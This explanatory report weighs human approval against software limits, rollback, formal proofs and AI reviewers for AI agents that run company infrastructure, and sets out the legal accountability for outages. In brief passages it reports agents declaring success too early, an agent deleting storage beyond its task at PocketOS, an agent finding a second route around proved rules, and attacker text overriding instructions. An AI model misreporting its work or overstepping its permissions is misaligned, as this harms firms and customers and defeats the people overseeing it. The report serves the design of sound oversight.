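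CrowdStrike had an automated check for these detection files, but a bug in the check let the faulty one through. The company released new versions of its main software in stages and let customers delay them. It sent detection files to everyone at once, with no option to delay, because customers wanted protection against new attacks quickly.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that hadn't yet received it but didn't fix most of those that had already crashed, because they couldn't stay running long enough to download a correction. Engineers had to restart many of them by hand in a special mode and delete the file, which took days at some companies.

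Human approval would probably not have helped much, since an approver would have seen a routine file that had passed its check. A staged release would have limited the damage. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the affected computers and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The other customers would have gone without the new detection rules for an hour, which is a small risk even if attackers are fast. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for these files.

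### Buying time for a patch

A firm that finds a dangerous flaw in a central system can often block outside access to the vulnerable part while engineers test the patch, which protects the system without rushing the fix. If the flaw is in the page where business customers upload invoices, the firm could turn off uploads for a day and leave payments running. Blocking access is quick and easy to reverse, which makes it much more like isolating a laptop than patching a database. A firm could reasonably authorise an agent in advance to block access to a list of features that customers can manage without for a day.

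This doesn't work if the flaw is in something customers can't do without, such as the login page. The firm then has to weigh another day of exposure against the risk that an untested patch will lock everyone out. An agent can help estimate both risks, but the right choice also depends on facts such as whether tomorrow is payday. The few minutes an informed person needs to decide are unlikely to make the patch late.

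## Whether enforced limits and rollback can replace human approval

Software can replace human approval for actions that are frequent, easy to check and easy to undo. The best production evidence comes from systems that choose among a few such actions. A deletion, a payment or a data leak may cause harm that rollback can't repair, so a firm has to block or delay the action or have a person approve it.

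### One safe change, step by step

Suppose an agent finds that a new release is filling the payment service's memory and wants to return all 200 of the service's servers to the previous version. Software can carry out this change without asking anyone, in five steps:

1. It checks the preconditions. The previous version must still be available, the new release must not have changed how the database stores records, and nobody else may be changing the service.
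2. It previews the effects by listing the servers that will change and the capacity the service will lose while they restart. If the list includes a server from another service, the change stops here.
3. It applies the change to 10 servers.
4. It measures their health, comparing failed payments, response times and memory use with the other 190.
5. It continues or undoes the change. If the 10 servers are at least as healthy as the rest, it moves on to 50 and then to all 200. Otherwise it puts the 10 back as they were.

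The time needed for the health check depends on the fault. A version that crashes servers is obvious within seconds. But suppose a new version raises the share of failed payments from 1% to 2%, and the service handles 1,000 payments a minute, 50 of them on the changed servers. The software would need roughly half an hour, or about 1,600 payments on those servers, to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. In that time the change would cause about 16 extra failed payments, compared with about 320 if every server had changed at once.

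Some faults develop too slowly for a short check to catch. The payment service's faulty cache might take hours to fill the memory, so the original release could have passed a half-hour check. Other changes can't be limited to a few servers at first. If an agent alters a database table that every server uses, the change affects all of them immediately.

### What has to sit outside the agent

An agent that checks its own repair may get both the repair and the check wrong. In *Incident-Arena*, agents often declared success too early. Separate software should therefore check permissions, measure system health and decide whether to undo a change. It should also keep the log of the agent's actions and control the switch that stops the agent, so that a faulty agent can't alter either.

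Written instructions to the agent are a weak substitute because, as AWS points out, an attacker's text can override them. A control outside the model would still work.

Zhao and colleagues propose sending every change through a single gate and keeping read access separate from write access, even when one tool offers both. For example, a service mesh, which is software that carries traffic between a company's services, can show where requests are slowing down and can also redirect them. An agent that is just investigating slow payments needs only the first ability.

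Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its job requires. Unlike a check, this can stop mistakes that nobody anticipated. Few people would have written a rule against deleting storage to fix a login problem, but a token restricted to web addresses would have protected PocketOS.

Least privilege can't prevent an agent from misusing a permission it needs. The agent that rolls back the payment service must be able to replace the software on all 200 servers, and it might choose the wrong version. The staged release and the health check limit the damage from that kind of mistake.

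### Microsoft's Narya

Narya, a system that has run in Microsoft's Azure cloud, is the strongest evidence that software can make such decisions well in production. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes the system. Azure's customers rent virtual machines, many of which share a physical host. Narya uses hardware and software signals to predict which hosts are about to fail, then acts before the customers' machines go down.

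Narya can take only a few actions. It can stop placing new virtual machines on a suspect host, move the running ones to a healthy host, or restart the host's core software while preserving the machines on it. To learn which action works best, it tries different ones on hosts with similar symptoms and counts the interruptions that follow.

Over 15 months in production, Narya reduced interruptions to virtual machines by an average of 26% compared with Azure's previous fixed strategy. This figure is better evidence than a benchmark score because it measures what happened to customers' machines.

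Both strategies were automatic, though, so the comparison doesn't show what human approval would have added. It probably wouldn't have added much, because if Narya wrongly suspects a host and moves its virtual machines, the usual result is a brief pause. In the approval rule, *L* is small, and an engineer's time would cost more than most of the mistakes.

Narya is also not a language-model agent that can write arbitrary commands, so its result may not carry over to one. Newer agents have production results too, mostly for diagnosis. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a research review, describes one called XiHe that assisted with more than 3,000 incidents in 12 months and cut the time to find a cause by 25.8%. But the review cautions that every such production report comes from the operator that built the agent. Narya's result also comes from the operator that built it.

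### Google's data-centre cooling

Google gave AI direct control of physical infrastructure in 2018. Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, of Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind, explain how in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018). An earlier version of the system only recommended settings, and operators found that applying them took too much effort.

Every five minutes, the new system read thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and picked the best combination that met its safety constraints. It discarded actions in which it had low confidence. Each remaining action had to satisfy limits written by operators, and the data centre's own control system then checked it against a separate set. Operators could take back control at any time, and ordinary rule-based controls took over if the AI failed.

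Energy savings grew from about 12% at launch to about 30% after nine months. Google had kept the AI within a narrower range of settings than the equipment allowed, giving up some savings for safety.

DeepMind later tried the approach in buildings that Google didn't run. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) report savings of about 9% and 13% at two sites in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. Jim Gao, one of the engineers behind the 2018 system, has since co-founded Phaidra, which sells AI control for data-centre cooling and other industrial equipment.

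Cooling suits this kind of control unusually well because the goal is a number, the safe temperatures are known, and a large building warms up slowly enough for a backup system to take over. By contrast, the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds and had no equivalent of a safe temperature range.

### STRATUS and the conditions for a safe undo

STRATUS, one of the two published systems with write access in Zhao and colleagues' audit, gives a language-model agent more freedom and relies on undoing its mistakes. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) call its guarantee transactional no-regression in *STRATUS*. The system groups a few commands into a transaction, which it either keeps or undoes as a whole. It scores how bad the system's condition is before the transaction (*μ*₀) and after it (*μ*₁), and keeps the changes only if

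*μ*₁ ≤ *μ*₀.

Suppose the score is the number of active alerts. If there are 12 alerts and a repair raises the number to 15, STRATUS undoes the repair and tries something else. If the next attempt leaves seven, it keeps that one. By this score, a series of attempts can't leave the system worse than it began. STRATUS repaired at least 1.5 times as many failures as earlier agents on AIOpsLab and ITBench, according to *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems*.

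The guarantee depends on three assumptions, and ordinary actions can break each of them.

| Assumption | What it requires | An action that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Single writer | Nothing else changes the system during the transaction | An engineer installs an urgent security patch on the same service, and the agent's undo removes it |
| Faithful undo | Undoing an action restores the earlier state exactly | The agent restarts a server that held customers' shopping carts only in memory |
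| Bounded risk | The agent can run only a limited number of commands before the next check | A single command opens the customer database to the internet, and an intruder copies it before the check |

The score would also miss the last example. Copying a database may raise no alert, so *μ*₁ could equal *μ*₀ and STRATUS would keep the change.

A firm can enforce the single-writer assumption by locking a service while an agent works on it, but the lock would also delay an engineer with an urgent fix. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes labelling every write with the task that caused it, so that software can undo one agent's work without undoing another's. Undoing a task is hard because it may edit files, add rows to a database and call an outside web service, and these systems keep old versions in different ways or not at all. If there is no old version to restore, the software must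 take a compensating action, such as refunding a charge.

Restoring even a perfect copy of an earlier state can erase valid work done since. Suppose an agent damages some customer addresses at 9:00 and the firm takes 60 genuine orders before anyone notices at 9:30. Restoring a copy saved just before 9:00 would repair the addresses but erase the orders. *DART* (2026) concludes that saved copies are necessary but not sufficient when later work has to survive. Software also needs a test of whether a particular rollback is acceptable.

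### Letting the agent decline to act

An agent that can recognise when it shouldn't act can avoid some mistakes that would otherwise need undoing. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (Dai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that chooses whether to make a repair, wait for more evidence, hand the case to a person or do nothing.

The software scores each possible repair from 0 to 1 on three risks: how many services it might disturb, how likely a rollback is to fail, and how uncertain the predicted outcome is. It rejects a repair if any score is over its limit. It then carries out the most promising remaining repair, but only if that looks better than calling an engineer.

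Dai and colleagues tested this on a 41-service ticket-booking application. In one case, a network fault cut off the payment service. A standard written procedure would have restarted the service, which could have corrupted payments in progress and disturbed six other services. The software rejected the restart because it scored 0.59 for irreversibility, just over the limit of 0.55. Instead, it drained the service's existing connections, and the incident ended in 52 seconds. A limit of 0.60 would have let the restart pass that check.

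An operator can also set a target for false repairs, meaning repairs that fail or make things worse. The table compares three targets with a policy of always following the standard procedure.

| Target for false repairs | Actual false repairs | Cases handed to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Standard procedure, no target | 18.3% | 0% |
| 20% | 16.2% | 18.4% |
| 10% | 11.2% | 36.5% |
| 5% | 7.8% | 48.2% |

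The software missed both stricter targets, and Dai and colleagues say their method is "not a formal guarantee". Much of the improvement may come from involving people more often. If the rates are shares of all decisions, as the formula for the target implies, a rate of 11.2% means the software made false repairs in about 17.6% of the cases it kept, close to the standard procedure's 18.3%. Handing a random 36.5% of cases to people and following the standard procedure in the rest would have produced false repairs in about 11.6% of all cases.

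The software also escalates fewer cases when engineers are busy. Under heavy load it escalated 2.8% of cases, compared with 7.2% for a version with a fixed threshold. This saves engineers' attention for the cases that need it most, but engineers are often busiest during large, unfamiliar outages, when the software's past experience is least useful. The test covered only 12 predefined repairs and used faults that the researchers had injected, so it doesn't show whether this trade-off is worthwhile in production.

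### AWS Greenlight and mathematical proof

AWS has proposed replacing human approvals with proof that an agent's actions follow a company's rules. In December 2026 it released a preview of Greenlight, which checks each tool call an agent makes against those rules and blocks any that break them. Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, reports the case that Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, made for it. Garman said that an agent with a 0.1% chance of error at each of 1,000 steps would get everything right only about 35% of the time (the figure is nearer 37%).

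*AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a service that starts by denying an agent access to every tool and network address, then lets the company decide which connections to allow. A language model drafts policies from material such as the company's procedures, security standards and records of past tool calls. Greenlight uses mathematical logic to find conflicting rules and any routes to systems the agent shouldn't reach. Before accepting a rule, staff can see which past calls it would have blocked. The approved rules run outside the agent, which can't change them.

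Proof has an advantage over testing because it covers every case in the model, not only the cases somebody tried. Greenlight also examines sequences of calls. Reading customer records and sending email may each be harmless, but an agent that can do both could leak the records. Frank Dickson of the analyst firm Dickson Research told CBINEWS (*AWS推出Greenlight*, 2026) that finding such combinations is one thing Greenlight adds to earlier products, which already enforced rules outside the agent.

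AWS's own example is an airline that handles 100,000 rebookings a day. If 1% go wrong, that affects

100,000 × 0.01 = 1,000 travellers a day.

Faye (2026) writes in *AWS executives* that Greenlight suggested a rule against leaving anyone stranded, then produced a proof that the agent can't break it.

What a proof achieves depends on how the rule defines "stranded". Suppose it means that the agent may not cancel a booking until it has confirmed another. A proof could then show that no sequence of calls breaks the rule. The agent could still put a traveller on a flight three days later or a small child on a different plane from her parents. If 600 of the 1,000 daily errors involve cancelling too early and the other 400 involve a bad replacement, the proof rules out only the 600.

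Blocking an agent's action also can't get a new seat for a traveller whose airline has already cancelled the flight, and the traveller is stranded if the agent does nothing. A rule can stop the agent from closing the case and send the case to staff, but someone still has to find the traveller a way home.

The proof also assumes that the model matches the real system. Dickson told CBINEWS that Greenlight's analysis assumes a tool accurately reports what it did, so the proof doesn't cover an identity check that wrongly returns "verified". A rule written for one spelling of a value doesn't cover other spellings. The permissions check applies to the gateway a customer names and doesn't confirm that the agent can't reach a different one. An agent that found a second route, as the one at PocketOS did, could therefore act outside rules that were proved correct.

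Wheatley reports AWS's view that a company will need to test each rule only once. That can be true only while the tools stay the same. If an airline's booking tool starts to confirm seats before payment clears, the earlier test no longer shows that the rule works.

Choosing the rules remains difficult. Dickson's summary is that mathematics can prove that a rulebook is consistent but not that it is right. Records of past calls include things agents shouldn't have done, so rules drafted from them could permit those actions. Greenlight also suggests rule changes based on recent activity for staff to approve. If a tired engineer approves one bad restart, it causes one outage, but approving a bad rule permits that restart every time.

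### AI systems as reviewers

Another AI model can judge things that are hard to capture in rules, such as whether deleting storage is a sensible way to fix a login problem. It also reads quickly and doesn't get bored. Claude Code's classifier, for instance, blocked far more of the planted dangerous commands than people did. But a second reviewer, human or AI, adds little if it misses the same things as the first, which is a particular risk with copies of one model.

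Agents may also check less carefully when they work in a team. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming tasks to a single agent and to a team of nine agents, made up of a project manager and eight coders. One task was to write a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and kept costs low. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's.

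Across the five Claude models in the study, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average. Each coder on a team tended to treat its own part as its whole job, and the teams ran the finished program on real data less often, found fewer of its dangerous mistakes, and fixed fewer of those they found. After Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for the differences in testing, finding and fixing, the gap shrank to about four points.

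Having the agents review each other's work didn't reliably solve this, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. It helped more to name one agent as safety lead, responsible for the whole program and free to change any part of it, though the effect varied across models. The most reliable arrangement combined a lead with a written safety specification from the project manager.

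The results varied a lot by task. When the agents built a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview's team did only three points worse than the single agent. The study also used no models from other developers and no live infrastructure. Still, the problem could arise in operations if a network agent, a database agent and a release agent each confirmed that its own part worked while nobody checked whether customers could pay. A firm could make one agent responsible for running a test purchase after every change and give it permission to roll the change back.

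A safety lead of this kind is still an AI agent, and it can misjudge what is safe. Fixed limits have to apply to it as well, particularly if it has wider permissions than the agents it checks.

### What a rollback can't restore

A rollback can restore a company's systems without reversing what has already happened outside them. The table lists three harms that remain after a rollback and what a firm can do about each beforehand.

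| What the agent did | What a rollback restores | What remains | What would help beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted a database and its backups | Nothing, if the backups are gone | The lost records | A copy that the agent's credentials can't reach |
| Sent 5,000 supplier payments twice | The company's own accounts | Money in other people's banks, which the firm has to ask for | A limit on total payments and a delay before large batches leave |
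| Published customer data | The old access settings | Copies that strangers have made | No permission to publish or export the data |

Delays can make some irreversible actions reversible. If a system hides a deleted database for 48 hours before erasing it, or holds a batch of payments for an hour, someone has time to notice and cancel. But a delay only helps if someone is looking, so the firm also needs an alert for unusual deletions and payments.

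Few firms seem to have practised this kind of recovery. Faye reports that in a small study by theCUBE Research, only four of the 25 technology and security leaders had tested an incident involving AI or an agent. Eleven acknowledged that they couldn't fully reconstruct what agents had done across their systems. Recovery depends on that reconstruction, because restoring the agent doesn't undo what it did to records and transactions. To save the 60 genuine orders in the earlier example, engineers have to know exactly which addresses the agent changed.

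*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends recording agents' steps in a log that software can add to but not rewrite. It also advises firms to test recovery by causing faults on purpose, because a system that looks recoverable in a diagram may fail in practice. A firm could let an agent damage 500 customer records in a test copy. After processing some new orders there, the firm could check whether its engineers can repair the records without losing the orders. If they can't, the firm shouldn't count on rollback when it decides what the agent may do alone.

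### The work that remains for people

People still have to set the rules, even when software drafts them. Someone has to decide whether 0.55 is the right limit for irreversibility and whether a three-day wait counts as being stranded. These decisions require knowledge of the business and agreement between departments that may want different things. Shashi Bellamkonda of the research firm Info-Tech told CBINEWS that a finance team can set a maximum refund, but an instruction to use good judgement with upset customers needs a person to interpret it. *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) reports that Garman told companies that install AWS products that customers "need your help" to use tools such as Greenlight. Those companies would be paid for that help, but Bellamkonda's example suggests that customers do need it.

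People also handle the incidents that software escalates. If a firm had 1,000 incidents a month and its software escalated them at the 36.5% rate in Dai and colleagues' test, engineers would receive 365. These would tend to be the uncertain, risky or irreversible cases, so they would take longer than average. A firm that cut its team by 63.5% to match the share of incidents it had automated would probably have too few engineers.

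Finally, someone has to be able to stop the system, and stopping has to leave it in a safe state. Google's cooling system could return to ordinary controls, but an agent that stops halfway through a release may leave 100 servers on one version and 100 on another. The firm has to decide in advance whether the software should finish the change, undo it or pause it, and engineers have to practise taking over from that point.

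## Who is answerable when an agent causes an outage

When an AI agent causes an outage, the firm that deployed it usually has to answer for the damage, and sometimes its senior managers do too. Most of the laws that apply require managers to supervise their systems properly, or to take reasonable care when setting them up, but don't require a person to approve each action. Contracts and insurance often leave the firm with most of the cost.

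### Four kinds of responsibility

The word "responsible" can mean several things after an outage, and they don't always fall on the same person.

| Kind of responsibility | After an outage | Can an AI agent have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Causing the harm | The agent deleted the database | Yes |
| Being legally liable | The firm compensates customers whose orders it lost | No |
| Being answerable to a regulator or board | The head of operations explains why the agent had permission to delete it | No |
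| Being able to explain what happened | Engineers reconstruct the command, the permission and the missing check | Partly, since it can search the records, but its account of its own reasons is weak evidence |

An agent can't be liable because it isn't a legal person. It owns nothing, so a court can't make it pay. After the chatbot on Air Canada's website gave a customer wrong advice about a discount, the airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$800.

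Being answerable means having to justify a decision and face consequences, such as losing a bonus or a job. Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on responsible AI, says, "The only accountable entity is the human being." A vendor can retrain a model that made a bad choice, but that repairs the model without giving the regulator anyone to question.

It can still be hard to say which person is answerable for an agent's mistake. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026), an IBM article, quotes IBM consultant James Cook, who describes an agent that explains a parental leave policy, works out an employee's eligibility and files the request. If the agent gets something wrong, the responsible party could be HR, IT, compliance or whoever runs the leave process. Infrastructure has the same problem. If an agent changes a network route to fix a database, the network team,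 the database team and the team that runs the agent may each think another team is responsible for the result.

A firm can also be fully liable for an outage it can't explain. Amazon and the press disagreed over Kiro partly because they confused causing harm with being answerable for it. The agent could have chosen the deletion while the company was at fault for the permissions.

### What European law requires

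*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it safely, and they must be made aware of automation bias. The article requires people to confirm individual decisions only when a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features. Two people must then verify the match, with some exceptions for police and border control.

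Most agents that run corporate infrastructure probably fall outside this rule. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that the high-risk list covers AI used as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July, a system used only for non-safety aspects of automation, performance or efficiency isn't a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

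In draft examples from the European Commission, a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud data centre is high-risk, but systems that manage trouble tickets or optimise a network are not. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that the draft guidelines also exclude systems intended only for cybersecurity from the high-risk category. An agent that restarts a payment service would therefore probably not be high-risk, even if a bad restart could cost millions.

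Giving a system more authority could change its risk classification. One of the Commission's examples is a system that warns electricity grid operators of a coming outage. It isn't high-risk, partly because it only gives a warning and operators decide what to do. A grid company that later let the system switch power loads by itself could no longer rely on that reasoning.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The July amendment postponed the rules for critical infrastructure from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Most systems already in use when the rules take effect will be exempt until their design changes significantly.

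Banks, insurers and other financial firms have stricter duties under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Article 5 gives a firm's management body "ultimate responsibility" for technology risk and requires its members to know enough to assess that risk. A bank that buys an agent from a vendor remains fully responsible for complying with DORA.

DORA also comes closest to requiring approval of single actions. Under Article 9, firms must ensure that all changes to their systems are "recorded, tested, assessed, approved, implemented and verified in a controlled manner". More detailed rules require the people or teams who approve changes to be independent of those who request and make them. A firm would find it hard to comply with these rules if it let an agent propose, approve and make its own changes.

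DORA doesn't explicitly require a person to approve each change separately. A bank could argue that it approved a class of changes in advance, such as undoing any release less than an hour old. That argument seems reasonable for a routine rollback but much weaker for a repair the agent has just invented.

The NIS2 Directive covers cybersecurity in sectors such as energy, transport, health and cloud computing. EU countries had to write it into national law by October 2024, and many were late. Article 20 requires a company's management body to approve its security measures, oversee them and take training. Countries must make it possible to hold managers liable for breaches of the rules. If one of the most important companies ignores an order to fix a problem, the authorities can seek a temporary ban on its chief executive. Managers have to approve the policy on what agents may do, but NIS2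 doesn't require them or anyone else to approve each action.

### Senior managers in Britain and directors in America

Britain's regime for financial firms assigns important functions to named senior managers. In larger firms, one of them is responsible for internal operations and technology. If the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area, regulators can penalise the manager for failing to take steps that someone in the job could reasonably be expected to take.

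Regulators have already applied this regime to an IT failure. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many had trouble using their accounts for weeks. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. They found that he hadn't taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed its main IT supplier properly, and had relied too readily on the supplier's assurances that it was ready. A manager who gives an agent write access because the vendor calls it safe could be in a similar position.

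American directors have a looser duty. Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, where courts have recognised a duty of oversight since the *Caremark* case of 1996. Directors breach it if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring the company's main risks, or if they set one up and knowingly ignore its warnings. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a case to proceed against directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell, whose board had no system for monitoring food safety before a deadly listeria outbreak.

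Directors rarely lose shareholder lawsuits over poor oversight, because the shareholders have to show bad faith. In 2022 a Delaware court dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company that hackers had used to reach its customers' systems. The board had overseen cybersecurity poorly, but that didn't amount to bad faith. Directors who ask about agents and make a mistake are therefore much less likely to be held liable than directors who never ask.

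| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it mainly requires | Must a person approve each action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Applies to critical infrastructure from 2 December 2027 | Effective supervision of high-risk systems | No, except for some biometric identification |
| DORA | In force for financial firms since January 2025 | A responsible management body and controlled changes | It requires approval of changes, but not clearly one at a time or by a person |
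| NIS2 | In force through national laws | Managers who approve and oversee security measures | No |
| UK senior managers regime | In force for financial firms | A responsible person who takes reasonable steps | No |
| Delaware duty of oversight | In force through court decisions | A good-faith effort by directors to monitor major risks | No |

### Official guidance asks for more

Government cybersecurity agencies recommend more human approval than most of these laws require. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partners from seven countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It covers systems that control physical equipment such as pumps and power lines. It states that "humans are responsible for functional safety" and advises operators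 to limit AI's active control of these systems without a human in the loop.

The advice allows agents some freedom to act within limits. Where AI updates the control logic itself, operators can set safety thresholds and have a person step in when the system crosses one. They should also be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. CISA lists keeping operators in practice for an emergency as one benefit of human decision-making.

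CISA and five other agencies followed with guidance on AI agents in May 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them unrestricted access. An agent shouldn't take a high-impact action without human approval, and people should decide which actions need it. The agencies also want firms to write down who is legally accountable for an agent and who owns the risk.

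If firms followed this guidance closely, few would let an agent change production alone. It gives system resets as an example of an action that needs a checkpoint, but in the earlier calculation, approving a restart cost about 200 times as much as it saved. The two are partly compatible because the agencies ask for checkpoints where an error would be expensive. An error in restarting one of 200 identical servers usually isn't expensive, but an error in restarting the main database may be.

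The Australian Government has a more flexible standard for its own agencies. It allows either a human in the loop or a human on the loop, as long as people can intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions.

None of this guidance binds a private company, but it could matter after an outage, when a regulator asks whether a manager took reasonable steps. A firm whose agent deleted critical records without approval would have to explain why it disregarded advice from six security agencies.

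### What the contracts say

A typical agent involves at least two suppliers. A software vendor sells the agent, and a model developer supplies the AI model inside it. The firm using the agent may have a contract only with the vendor.

Standard terms put most of the risk on the customer. Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms made customers responsible for judging whether the model's output suited their purpose, "including where human review is appropriate". They limited Anthropic's liability to the fees the customer had paid in the previous 12 months and excluded liability for lost profits, revenue and data. AWS's standard customer agreement has a similar 12-month limit and excludes liability for losses caused by a service being unavailable. AWS's terms for AI services also make customers responsible for actions they take, or fail to take, based on their use of those services.

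Suppose a firm pays a vendor $200,000 a year on terms like these, and the vendor's agent deletes a database. The firm loses $4.5 million in profits and spends $500,000 on repairs. It can't claim the lost profits, and the limit reduces its claim for repairs to $200,000, which is 4% of its total loss. To get even that, it has to show that the vendor broke the contract, which is difficult if the agent worked as described and the firm had given it permission to delete data. If the vendor tries to recover the money from the model developer, it will probably face a similar limit.

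The dispute between Delta Air Lines and CrowdStrike shows how large the gap between a customer's losses and a vendor's liability can be. Delta estimated that CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024 cost it more than $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract capped its liability in the single-digit millions. Delta sued, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge let it pursue a claim of gross negligence, which can override such a cap. Large customers can also negotiate higher caps before they sign. Many AI vendors promise to defend customers against copyright claims, but few make a comparable promise about outages.

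New laws could move some of the cost to developers. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). A shopper whose data an agent leaked might well count as a third party, but it is less clear that the firm that deployed the agent would.

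The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim for injury, damaged property and lost personal data without proving that the maker was careless. Companies can't claim under it, and it doesn't cover data used for professional purposes, so it wouldn't have helped PocketOS recover the cost of its deleted database.

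Model developers have duties to regulators too. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for the most capable models must decide who oversees, owns, monitors and independently checks their systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to society (European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026). The code doesn't give a firm a way to recover money when an agent breaks its payment system.

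### What insurers cover

Some insurers have begun to exclude claims involving AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals, which rules out almost any claim arising from a company's use of AI. If shareholders sue an executive over an outage caused by an agent, a policy with that exclusion might not pay.

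Some companies sell insurance specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays for some losses when an AI system performs worse than expected.

Many firms would look first to their cyber insurance, which often covers income lost through accidental system failures as well as attacks. It may be unclear whether a deletion was accidental if an agent with valid permission chose to make it, so the firm needs to check the policy's wording beforehand. Cover for lost income also often begins only after a waiting period, commonly eight hours or more. With an eight-hour wait, the policy would pay nothing for income lost in a six-hour outage.

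Insurers have good reason to be cautious. They can usually cover one firm's losses because other customers are paying premiums and making no claims. If thousands of customers use the same model and an update makes it delete the wrong files, they may all claim at once.

### Does accountability require a human in the loop?

People who favour approval gates often argue that accountability requires a person to approve what an agent does. Somebody has to answer for an outage, they say, and an agent can't, but it would be unfair to blame people for something they didn't control.

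This conclusion follows only if people must exercise control at the moment of action, and the argument includes no support for that premise. People can also control a system by designing it, limiting what it can do, and deciding whether to deploy it. Nobody approved the DNS plan deletion that took down part of AWS in October 2025, yet AWS was plainly answerable for it because it had built the clean-up process and decided to let it run alone. Similarly, regulators penalised Abarca for how he had managed a project over many months.

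Approval at the moment of action doesn't guarantee control either. If a request to delete a volume doesn't show what the volume holds, the log will record who approved it and when, but that person will have had little control over the result.

A more serious objection is that nobody can predict what an agent will do. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that when a machine learns its own behaviour, its makers may not control it well enough to deserve blame for the results. Nobody at PocketOS could have guessed that an agent would delete storage to fix a login problem, but they could have foreseen that an agent with a token that could delete storage might use it. A manager can be responsible for leaving such a serious mistake possible without having predicted it. Even when the harm was unforeseeable and no individual did anything wrong, a court may still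 make the firm pay.

Controlling an agent through its design can leave no one clearly answerable for an outage, because many people contribute to the agent's permissions and each can blame someone else. An approval gate at least identifies one person who approved the action. A firm can get the same benefit by making one manager responsible for the agent's permissions and giving that manager the power to withdraw them.

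An approver may still make better decisions by knowing something that the designers couldn't, but that doesn't show that accountability is impossible without one.

### The moral crumple zone

An approval gate can also lead people to blame the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish studied accidents in which people blamed a human operator who had only limited control over an automated system. Her term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

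One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the command to close the valve, but operators took it to mean that the valve was closed. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators, although they had acted on misleading information.

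The person nearest to a failure is sometimes partly to blame. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a television show on a phone. Vasquez later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber, although investigators also criticised its weak safety culture and poor supervision of drivers. Vasquez could have watched the road but didn't choose how the car detected pedestrians or how Uber monitored its drivers.

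### One outage, approved by a junior engineer

Suppose a payment company's agent finds at 3 a.m. that payments are slow and asks to restart the main database. The engineer on call has been in the job for eight months, and this is the fortieth request of the night. The agent tells the engineer only that the restart will take 60 seconds, and doesn't mention that another team is changing the structure of the database. The engineer approves, the restart leaves that change half finished, and customers can't make payments for six hours, costing the company $2 million.

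The company did what it should under the argument from accountability, because it kept a person in the loop and logged who it was. But that person couldn't see the one fact that mattered, and had no say over what the request contained or how many requests arrived. Other people had much more control over the outcome.

| Who | What they controlled | What they should have to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Junior engineer | Whether to approve the restart | Why it looked safe, given what the request showed |
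| Engineer who set up the agent | Its permissions and the checks before a restart | Why nothing blocked a restart during a change to the database |
| Head of operations | Staffing, training and the number of requests | Why one inexperienced person handled 40 requests alone |
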